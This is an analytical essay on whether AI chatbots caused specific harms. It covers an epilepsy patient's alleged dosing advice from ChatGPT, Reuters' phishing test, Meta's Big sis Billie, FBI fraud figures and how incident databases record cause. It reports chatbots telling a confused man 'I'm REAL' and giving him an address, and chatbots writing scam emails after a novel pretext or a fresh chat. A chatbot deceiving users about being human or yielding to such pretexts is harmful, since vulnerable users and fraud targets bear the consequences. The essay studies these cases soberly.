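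By 10 February Wan had stopped the drug completely and was reporting fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. According to the complaint, ChatGPT assured her that this was only withdrawal and that in most cases the brain would recover to be "clearer, lighter" than before. This is the clearest example of a dangerously wrong answer among the alleged replies. She was frightened enough to ask, so a reply telling her to get emergency care might have worked, but there were only about two days left for it to do so.

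#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. The withdrawal may protect other people, but it doesn't change what the model did while she was using it. 凤凰网 also reports that the company said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, a reply similar to the one it gave in the bromide case. That argument is weaker if the product told a patient to keep information from her doctor.

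EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) made clear that no court had tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death. Harrison Dupré's headline, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026), presented the coaching as fact. The transcripts may justify the word "coached", but the headline does not mention that the lower dose seems to have been Wan's idea.

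| | Refund | Salt substitute | Epilepsy medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot wrote | Undisputed, on a screenshot | Unknown | In transcripts that a newspaper has read |
| Did the user believe it? | Yes, the tribunal found | Probably, by his account | Often, but with many doubts |
| Did the user act on it? | Yes | Yes, if his account is right | Yes, as alleged |
| Would the user have acted otherwise without it? | Yes, the tribunal found | Uncertain | Disputed |
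| Did the act cause the loss? | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably |

A related suit depends on an even narrower counterfactual. CBS News reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in 2025, allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. Nelson might have used drugs anyway, but his parents can still establish factual cause if he would not have combined those two without the alleged advice.

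### Trials of people who consult a model

These cases don't show how often consulting a chatbot about health harms people or how often it helps them. Randomized trials can measure the average effect on people's health decisions, because chance alone determines who gets the chatbot.

In the best-known trial with members of the public, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used their normal sources, such as a search engine. The participants read short descriptions of medical problems, ten in all, written by doctors. They had to decide what kind of care the person described needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible.

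| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models had most of the necessary medical knowledge, but users left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they often failed to include it in their answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

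Doctors can have the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 by itself scored well above both groups. However, in a later trial by the same group, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than the others.

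People can also believe a model too readily. Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, gave 300 people written answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. The participants had trouble telling the two apart, trusted even the model's inaccurate answers, and were often willing to follow them. Their stated intentions may not match what they would do when ill, but the result helps explain how people can come to act on a wrong answer.

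The harm a model causes therefore depends on how often people follow its advice as well as how accurate it is. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask a model whether to see a doctor, and that half would choose wrongly without it. One model gives 100 wrong answers, and people follow its advice 30% of the time. Thirty people act on a wrong answer, 15 of whom would otherwise have chosen correctly. A more accurate model gives 40 wrong answers, but people follow its advice 90% of the time. Thirty-six people act on a wrong answer, 18 of whom would otherwise have chosen correctly. The more accurate model does slightly more harm because people follow its advice more often. It also does far more good, since it leads 432 people who would have chosen wrongly to choose correctly, compared with 135 for the first model.

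Bean and colleagues' results don't transfer easily to someone like Wan. Their participants had one conversation about an imagined illness. Wan had a real illness, had used ChatGPT for three years and returned to the same question for weeks. A long history could give the model more of the background it needs, and could also make the user more likely to follow its advice. The trial also used models from 2024. Newer ones answer medical questions more accurately, but testing a model alone cannot show whether users give it the necessary information or act on its reply.

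## Fraud by chatbot and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Criminals use chatbots to write deceptive messages, and the recipients may never learn that a chatbot wrote them. These cases differ from those of the airline passenger, the man who ate bromide and Bowen Wan, whom nobody set out to mislead. A chatbot can also deceive its own user without a criminal being involved. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a confused 76-year-old man, died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

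### Scam mail for older volunteers

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get people to click on a harmful link or reveal private information. Reuters (2025) tested whether six popular chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all complied after mild coaxing or a simple pretext, such as that the emails were for a novel. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused one request and granted it a few minutes later in a new chat.

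The reporters then chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, written by five of the chatbots. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, sent several of them to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to join a study of emails. About 11% clicked on a link.

The test is good evidence that the chatbots' safeguards were weak and that some people fall for phishing emails written by chatbots. But it can't show whether AI made phishing more effective, because none of the volunteers received emails written by a person. For comparison, Reuters cited a 5.8% success rate in simulated phishing that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their own employees. Employees may differ from retirees, and Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, whereas each volunteer had several chances to click. If each volunteer received three emails and the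 chances of clicking on each were independent, 11% of people clicking would correspond to clicks on about 4% of emails, which is below Proofpoint's rate.

### What the fraudster would have sent instead

An earlier experiment did include emails written by people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to four groups. The participants expected marketing emails.

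| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

The researchers report in their summary that the AI emails performed 350% better than the ordinary spam used as a control. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison applies only to a fraudster who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam. A fraudster who would otherwise have written as well as the experts would have got no more clicks by using AI.

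The equal scores are also imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The true difference between the AI and the experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. Their tasks also differed. The AI searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote them a personal message, while the experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group.

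Newer work has not settled the matter. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate emails for suspiciousness rather than sending emails to real targets. One group rated AI-written emails, and another rated real phishing emails from an industry collection. Such ratings can show whether AI-written emails look convincing, but not how many people would click on them. AI may also have written some of the real phishing emails, since criminals use it too.

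The harm due to AI is the difference between the harm the fraudster did with it and the harm the fraudster would have done without it. This difference depends on the number of messages as well as their quality, as three invented examples of fraudsters show.

| Without AI | With AI | Extra victims due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 skilled messages, 5 victims | 100 messages, 5 victims | 0 |
| 100 crude messages, 1 victim | 100 messages, 5 victims | 4 |
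| 100 skilled messages, 5 victims | 1,000 messages, 50 victims | 45 |

AI lets the third fraudster send ten times as many messages, so it accounts for 90% of his victims even though the messages are no more persuasive than before. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who have already lost their savings to one fraudster have nothing left for another to take, and spam filters block senders who write too often.

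AI makes personal messages much cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write an email by hand, while their software did the same work for about four cents. They calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. But their model assumes that experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient, although in the experiment the experts wrote one email for about 25 people. Under the model's middle assumptions, with Russian wages, phishing loses $2 an hour when experts write the emails and earns $95 an hour when AI does. If the 30 minutes are spread over all the recipients, the experts' emails earn about $80 an hour. AI therefore saves the most when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. The researchers also point out this limit of the experts' method.

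#### ChatGPT in the scam compounds

Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held on the Myanmar-Thailand border until April 2025, called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing".

That makes it likely that ChatGPT contributed to some frauds, but the compounds would have gone on defrauding people without it. They had forced labor, and their workers could have followed scripts. A chatbot probably made the most difference in translation, because it let workers deceive people whose language they could not write. A victim who lost money that way might show that the fraud would have failed without a chatbot, but it is harder to show that the fraud depended on ChatGPT specifically, because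 a rival chatbot could have translated the same messages. This is similar to the "available elsewhere" defense in the Florida State case. OpenAI told Reuters that it works to identify and disrupt such misuse.

### The FBI's $893 million

A widely quoted figure for losses to AI-enabled fraud in the United States comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that it tagged "AI Related", with reported losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the $20.9 billion reported for all internet crime.

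The tag means only that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Shadow AI Watch quotes the FBI as telling the technology news site The Register that it identifies these complaints from what people write and the keywords they use. The tag would therefore miss a complaint from someone who spent months writing to a chatbot without realizing it, and could include one from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading platform" even if the fraudsters used no AI. It also covers cloned voices and fake videos, so the total includes more than chatbot fraud.

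The FBI counts the whole loss in every complaint tagged as involving AI and does not estimate how much the victim would have lost to the same fraudster without AI. About $659 million of the $893 million is also tagged as involving cryptocurrency, so the same dollars could appear in a headline about crypto-enabled fraud. A headline about either technology could fairly describe what the complaints mention, but it wouldn't show how much of the loss that technology caused.

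Investment scams account for $632 million of the total. The average loss in the tagged investment complaints was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. AI may make these scams more costly, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

Press reports made the figures sound more certain. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", whereas the FBI calls it losses in complaints with a "reported AI-nexus". SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor if every tagged complaint involved AI and the only error were that the tag missed some complaints. The $893 million could overstate or understate the losses AI caused.

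Suppose that AI played a part in 80% of the tagged losses, and that 30% of those would not have happened without it. AI would then have caused 24% of the $893 million, or about $214 million. But if it also played an unnoticed part in another $3 billion of losses, the same 30% rate would add $900 million.

The FBI infers too much from the gap between the losses tagged as AI-related and the total. It notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion overall, "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. Some victims surely don't, but most of the gap could come from scams that involved no AI.

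### The woman in New York

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having episodes of confusion and had got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. Horwitz (2025) tells the rest of his story in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats.

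Wongbandue had begun using Facebook Messenger to write to Big sis Billie, a chatbot character that Meta had created and first promoted with Kendall Jenner. Their whole conversation was about a thousand words long. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. It flirted with him and said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

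Wongbandue and the chatbot, Billie, both suggested meeting. Early on, he suggested that Billie visit him. The chatbot later proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend, and he offered to travel instead. When he asked where Billie lived, it gave him an address in New York City and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss. The headline's word "invited" is fair, but he first suggested the trip to New York.

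On 25 March he packed a suitcase and told Linda he was going to visit a friend. She and their daughter, Julie, tried to talk him out of it. Linda took him to a hardware store to distract him, then hid his phone. That evening their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 he set off for the station at a jog. About half an hour later he fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick, about two miles away. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck". Meta declined to comment on his death.

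### Would he have gone?

Without the chatbot, Wongbandue would almost certainly not have set out for New York that evening. The chat was his only known reason to go, and Linda pointed out to him that he no longer knew anyone there.

Julie told Horwitz that if Billie had not claimed to be real, "that would probably have deterred him from believing there was someone in New ...". This is a more careful claim than most relatives make in such cases, because she identifies the reply that should have been different and says "probably". The transcript supports her claim, since Wongbandue asked several times whether Billie was real. This suggests that he had doubts and that a truthful answer might have strengthened them.

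Meta could point out that the chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, and that the letters "AI" appeared under Billie's name. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to indicate that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name. Wongbandue would have been much less likely to miss a direct answer to his question than either label.

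He ignored his wife, his daughter and the police that day, which is better evidence for Meta. But none of them knew that the friend was a chatbot. Linda thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him, and the family found the messages only the day after the fall. Their failure to dissuade him therefore doesn't show that he would have ignored Billie too.

A confused man might still have forgotten a truthful answer or failed to understand it. The chatbot could have protected him more reliably by refusing to give an address, because he would have had nowhere to go without one. Meta's internal chatbot rules, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

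If the chatbot was a but-for cause of the journey, it was probably a but-for cause of the death too. Had Wongbandue stayed home, he might have fallen there on another day, but a fatal fall that evening would have been very unlikely. The main uncertainty is why he fell. The death certificate lists the injuries that killed him, but a second stroke or a heart problem could have made him collapse, and that might have happened at home too. Medical records, a witness or security camera footage might help to settle why he fell.

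The incident databases summarized this chain of events differently. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) says the chatbot's deception "directly led to" his injury and death. The word "directly" leaves out the journey, the fall and whatever caused the fall. AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* says the chatbot was "linked to" his fatal fall, which is accurate but would be equally true if the connection were much weaker.

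### Was the fall a coincidence?

Under the *Restatement*'s risk rule, which also bore on the Setzer case, Meta would be liable for Wongbandue's death only if the death resulted from a risk that made the company's conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a hunter carelessly hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was a but-for cause of the broken toe, but it was careless because she might shoot someone, and an unloaded gun could have broken her toe just as easily. The hunter is therefore not liable for the broken toe, although he would be liable if the gun had gone off and injured someone.

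Courts that instead ask whether the harm was foreseeable usually reach the same result. Under either test, the answer in Wongbandue's case depends on how one describes what Meta did wrong.

Meta could argue that if it did anything wrong, it was to let a chatbot pass for a person. People object to that because it can break a user's heart, cost him money or make him neglect real relationships. A fall on the way to a station is a different kind of harm. Anyone who walks anywhere can fall, and Billie did not make the pavement more dangerous. The errand to the hardware store strengthens this argument. Linda took him there only because of the planned trip, so the chatbot would also have been a but-for cause if he had fallen in the store, but few people would want Meta to pay for that fall.

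His family could answer that the wrong was sending people on journeys to meet someone who did not exist. Meta had so many users that it should have expected some to be old, frail or confused, and Wongbandue had told the chatbot about his stroke. The dangers of such a journey include getting lost, being hit by a car and falling. The risk rule concerns the kind of harm and not its exact details, so it does not matter that nobody could have predicted the parking lot.

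A harm is a true coincidence when the conduct causes it without making that kind of harm more likely. If a speeding driver passes under a tree just as it falls, his speed put him there at the wrong moment, but driving fast does not generally make trees more likely to hit cars. Wongbandue's case is different. He was hurrying through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, which makes a fall more likely for a man of 76, and he was hurrying because he had been promised that someone was waiting for him.

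The family therefore has the better argument if he tripped while rushing to the station. Their argument would be much weaker if he had collapsed from an illness unrelated to the journey, or had reached New York safely and fallen in a hotel bathroom the next morning. Jurors could reasonably disagree about cases in between, such as a fall during a slow walk in daylight.

Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates, including one at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. The story appeared in August 2025, and since then Meta can hardly claim that it could not foresee someone getting hurt on the way to such a date.

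## How incident databases record the cause of a harm

An incident database is a public collection of reports of harm that implicate an AI system. Two of these databases described Thongbue Wongbandue's death in causal language of different strength. Researchers and policymakers use the entries to learn what goes wrong with AI and how often, so they can end up treating an entry's choice of verb as evidence about cause.

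### From news story to entry

Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database by entering its title, author, date and full text in a form. The database calls each source a "report" and its own short account of an event an "incident". A human editor checks whether the report describes an existing incident and, if it does, attaches the report to that incident. A second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's decision about the same event should not create another incident, so one death should count only once.

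For a new event, an editor at the AI Incident Database writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Other fields list the systems involved, their alleged developer and deployer, and the people allegedly harmed. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a lawsuit is pending, and to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged if the case settles without an admission. Editors can state an event as fact if the company admits it, and can state a violation as fact if a court or regulator formally finds one.

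The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that relies on software instead. The software collects news articles from around the world, groups those that seem to concern the same event, and classifies them. AI also writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. The OECD asks readers not to report any of this as its official view.

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers controversies as well as incidents, and a controversy can arise without any proven harm.

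The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reuses the AI Incident Database's reports, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model summarizes each incident and assigns it a type of risk and a cause. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each kind of harm. It is given only structured information about the harm for this step, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tracker's severity scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

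### What counts as a causal link

The AI Incident Database has the lowest threshold for what counts as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the events, even if it was not the main cause. Calling a system implicated does not imply that the company broke the law or that the product was defective.

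Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to apply a version of the but-for test by asking whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system. This is compatible with accepting allegations if editors apply the test to the story as alleged, much as Judge Conway did with the complaint in the Setzer case. An entry then means that someone has made a specific claim that, if true, means the chatbot made a difference. The test should still exclude some cases, such as those where the user would have found the same answer just as easily with a search engine and acted on it in the same way.

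The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Because it omits the word "alleged", the definition as written sets a stricter standard of proof. But the word "indirectly" allows for a long chain of events between the cause and the harm.

The strictest wording comes from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It requires a direct link between the AI and the harm, meaning that "the harm would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". The paper does not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, as an AI harm, because staff had failed to set the train's brakes after maintenance. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018,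 because the car's software had trouble recognizing jaywalkers as pedestrians.

Their longer explanation lets coders ask either whether the harm would have occurred without the system or whether it would have occurred if the system had behaved differently. The two comparisons can give different answers, for example when a chatbot failed to alert anyone to a user's plans. Two coders could therefore apply the direct-link test honestly to the same case and disagree.

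CSET's coders applied its definition to part of the AI Incident Database. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 incidents in law enforcement met the definition, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work. The total across all sectors is 174 of 268, or 65%, if no incident appears under two sectors. Some of the rest may have failed for reasons other than cause, such as a system too simple to count as AI. Still, a researcher who switched to CSET's definition could lose about a third of the cases.

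### One death in four schemes

Adam Raine's death shows how much the schemes differ. Three of them have recorded it, and the last row of the table applies CSET's published test to the same facts.

| Scheme | What it requires | How it treats Adam Raine's death |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm that implicates an AI system | One incident, with the chatbot's conduct described as alleged |
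| OECD monitor | AI directly or indirectly leads to harm | At least three entries, the latest with "directly led to severe harm" |
| MIT tracker | Inclusion in the AI Incident Database | Main cause "AI", intent "Unintentional", type "Overreliance and unsafe use" |
| CSET framework | No harm without the AI's behavior | A tangible harm, but an AI harm only if the coder accepts the parents' counterfactual |

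In the MIT row, "AI" is the answer to the question of which entity, if any, a report presents as the main cause of the risk. It looks like a finding about who was to blame, and the page displays it prominently while putting the words "presented as" in smaller explanatory text. Most coverage of the lawsuit led with the parents' account, so "AI" may be a correct answer even if a court later finds that ChatGPT made no difference. The label for the type of risk draws attention to how Adam used the product, which is closer to OpenAI's argument.

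### How qualifiers disappear

The OECD's entries described the cause of Adam's death with more certainty over eight months, though no court had ruled on it. The summary in OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) attributes the claims to the parents' lawsuit. The entry's explanation for its classification first cites the suit's allegations, then concludes that the use of ChatGPT "has directly or indirectly led to" harm. By April 2026, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) no longer used the word "alleged", and its summary stated as fact that ChatGPT provided "information and encouragement related to self-harm".

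Between those two entries, OpenAI had publicly denied that ChatGPT caused the death. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) covers that denial and offers a rare comparison of how the software handled different reports of the same facts. Four Japanese newspapers ran what seems to be one agency story under the same headline. The software's conclusion for one copy was that ChatGPT had "directly contributed" to the death. For another, it was that ChatGPT's use had "directly or indirectly" led to harm, "even if contested". The software classified a different agency's report of the denial as background, because that article "does not establish that the AI system directly or indirectly caused the harm".

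That last judgment followed the OECD's definition most closely. Elsewhere the software's rationale was that OpenAI's denial did not matter because a real harm had occurred. But the dispute is over whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, and the fact that he died does not settle that. In practice the monitor often includes cases on the basis of an allegation, as the AI Incident Database does, but describes them in the language of its stricter definition.

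Other entries have the same problem. The OECD monitor justifies its classification of Pierre's death in Belgium by stating that the death "directly resulted" from the chatbot and, one sentence later, that the chatbot "indirectly led" to it. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026) states as fact that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy to take his own life. The boy is probably Sewell Setzer, in which case the claim is a disputed allegation from a lawsuit that was settled. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England. According to the summary, he got past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming to be doing research, and its failure to stop him "directly contributed" to his death. The safeguards may well have been too weak, but whether stronger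 ones would have saved him depends on what he would have done after a refusal.

Human editors can also hedge too much. The three-sentence description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) uses "reportedly" four times and "allegedly" twice. It says that Adam "reportedly" died by suicide and that his parents have "reportedly" sued, although both facts are beyond dispute. A reader cannot tell which claims OpenAI contests.

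Researchers also drop qualifiers. In the abstract of their simulation study, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that AI "contributed" to harm in 18 "reported" cases. In the methods section, they write that chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to the harm, although they offer no new evidence about cause in between.

The late 2026 version of a volunteer-edited online list of deaths linked to chatbots states some causal claims as fact. It attributes one man's psychotic episode to "delusions caused by ChatGPT", although whether ChatGPT harmed him is the subject of his family's lawsuit. It says that ChatGPT had convinced a woman who died in June 2025 that she was a prophet. Its account of Adam's last months introduces the first allegations with "according to the lawsuit" but repeats others later without that phrase.

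The same list includes killings in which a suspect had asked a chatbot questions. South Korean police allege that a woman charged with two murders had asked ChatGPT about the dangers of mixing alcohol with drugs. If she used the answer, it may have contributed to the deaths. Florida prosecutors say that a man accused of killing two doctoral students had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. Like a search history, the question may be good evidence that he planned the killings, but it gives little reason to think that the students would have lived if he had never used a chatbot.

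Quoting a chatbot's messages is often better than describing them in hedged terms. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259*, on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, records that ChatGPT "allegedly encouraged his plans". The volunteers' list quotes two of the messages and calls them "seemingly encouraging". Readers can judge the quoted words for themselves if the quotations are accurate and complete, but some quotations in the Raine complaint were cut short. Neither entry establishes what Shamblin would have done without the messages.

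### What the databases miss and what they count twice

All of these collections depend heavily on the press, which biases them toward vivid cases. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the AI Incident Database's reports in March 2023 were in English. They concluded that the database probably undercounts incidents outside English-speaking countries and gives too much weight to newsworthy harms. The OECD monitor covers far more languages, as its Spanish and Japanese articles on the Raine case show, but it can't record a death that no newspaper reported.

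Hoffmann and Frase report that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both showed steep growth in incidents but substantially different totals. They attribute the difference mainly to different definitions and collection methods. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) adds that the two databases record different amounts of detail, which makes them hard to combine.

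Duplicate entries inflate some totals. Someone who added the OECD's entries to the AI Incident Database's incidents would count Adam's death at least four times. The number of reports attached to a single incident can also mislead. Of the eight attached to *Incident 1192*, two are the same BBC article at different web addresses, one is OpenAI's statement about the litigation, and another is a newspaper story about a different family's daughter. Software that groups articles can include unrelated ones. The OECD's November entry on the Raine case includes an article about retailers' holiday advertising, presumably because the article mentions ChatGPT.

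A single entry can also have many tags for harmed parties. *Incident 1192* lists nine, including Adam, "Minors", "Chatbot users" and "Vulnerable chatbot users". These tags help people find the entry, but the total for any tag depends on how editors happened to tag older cases. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two tags can change a company's total even when no new incident has occurred.

Evidence on agreement between coders is limited. CSET had two people classify each incident independently, and they agreed most consistently about deaths and less about intangible harms such as distress. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was unclear whether anyone was harmed. For the MIT tracker, Mylius estimates from spot checks that the severity ratings of roughly 20% of incidents differ from a person's by one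 or two points on a five-point scale, which can be the difference between a minor harm and a serious one.

Those checks concern what harm occurred and how bad it was. Two coders can agree that a boy died and that death is the most serious harm, but disagree about whether a chatbot caused it. To test causal coding fairly, researchers would give several coders the same log and news reports, ask each what would have happened without the chatbot, and publish how often they agreed.

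### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database held more than 540 incidents in June 2023. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports over 750 in 2024. The total can fall only if editors merge or remove entries. Even the number of new entries per year can rise for several reasons.

| | Users | Harms per million users | Share that become public | New entries |
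|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Later year, more use | 400 million | 1 | 10% | 40 |
| Later year, more attention | 100 million | 1 | 40% | 40 |
| Later year, more dangerous chatbots | 100 million | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| Later year, safer chatbots but more use and attention | 400 million | 0.5 | 20% | 40 |

The database would show the same fourfold increase in every later year, even though chatbots in the last row have become half as dangerous per user. Someone who saw only the entries could not tell the rows apart.

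Aviation records passenger miles, but AI has no equivalent measure of use. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Death counts alone would hide much of that improvement because air travel has grown. Comparisons between chatbot companies also need to account for use. If one company has 800 million users and 40 database entries while another has 20 million users and 4 entries, the larger company has ten times as many entries but a quarter as many per user. Even the per-user comparison would be unfair if one company's users were younger, or if reporters watched the larger company more closely.

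Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They add that a lack of entries for a country or industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

### What companies have to report

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, because companies have logs and user numbers that newspapers don't. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

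How strong the causal link must be before a provider has to report depends on the harm. Normally a provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the one a civil court applies, but the provider still decides whether it suspects its own product. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets "indirectly" broadly enough to include cases where a doctor harms a patient by relying on a system's wrong reading of a scan. By the same reasoning, a user's decision to act on a chatbot's answer would not automatically break the causal link.

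Many chatbot deaths may fall outside Article 73, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act. A separate provision requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

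California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal users. They do not have to report individual deaths or judge what caused them.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, for much the same reason as OpenAI's count of referrals to Adam. Suppose two companies each report 900 referrals. One had 1,000 users in crisis and referred 90% of them, while the other had 3,000 and referred 30%. A company could also report a higher number next year because more of its users were in distress or because it had improved its safeguards. The reports would be more useful if they included how many users showed signs of crisis and how many of those received no referral.

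### Suspicion first, assessment later

Drug regulators have long collected reports of harm before deciding what caused it. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, asks doctors and patients to report side effects even if they only suspect that a drug caused them. Specialists can then assess individual cases, for example with the Naranjo scale, and look for patterns across thousands of reports.

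One common method compares how often a problem appears in reports about different drugs. If 50 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (5%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%), the ratio is 5, which is a reason to investigate. It does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely, because nobody knows how many patients took it without a problem. Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a news story prompts 100 more people to report liver failure after taking the new drug, its share rises to 150 of 1,100 (13.6%), even though no more patients have fallen ill. Regulators therefore follow up with studies that compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

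Incident databases collect reports of suspected harm, as drug reporting systems do, but they have copied little of the follow-up. Nobody routinely goes back to an entry with medical records and a full chat log to judge whether the chatbot contributed. Drug reporting also makes it easier for companies to be candid, because American rules let a manufacturer report a suspected reaction while denying that the report is an admission that its drug caused the harm. An AI company facing dozens of lawsuits would have more reason to report a death promptly if it had the same protection.

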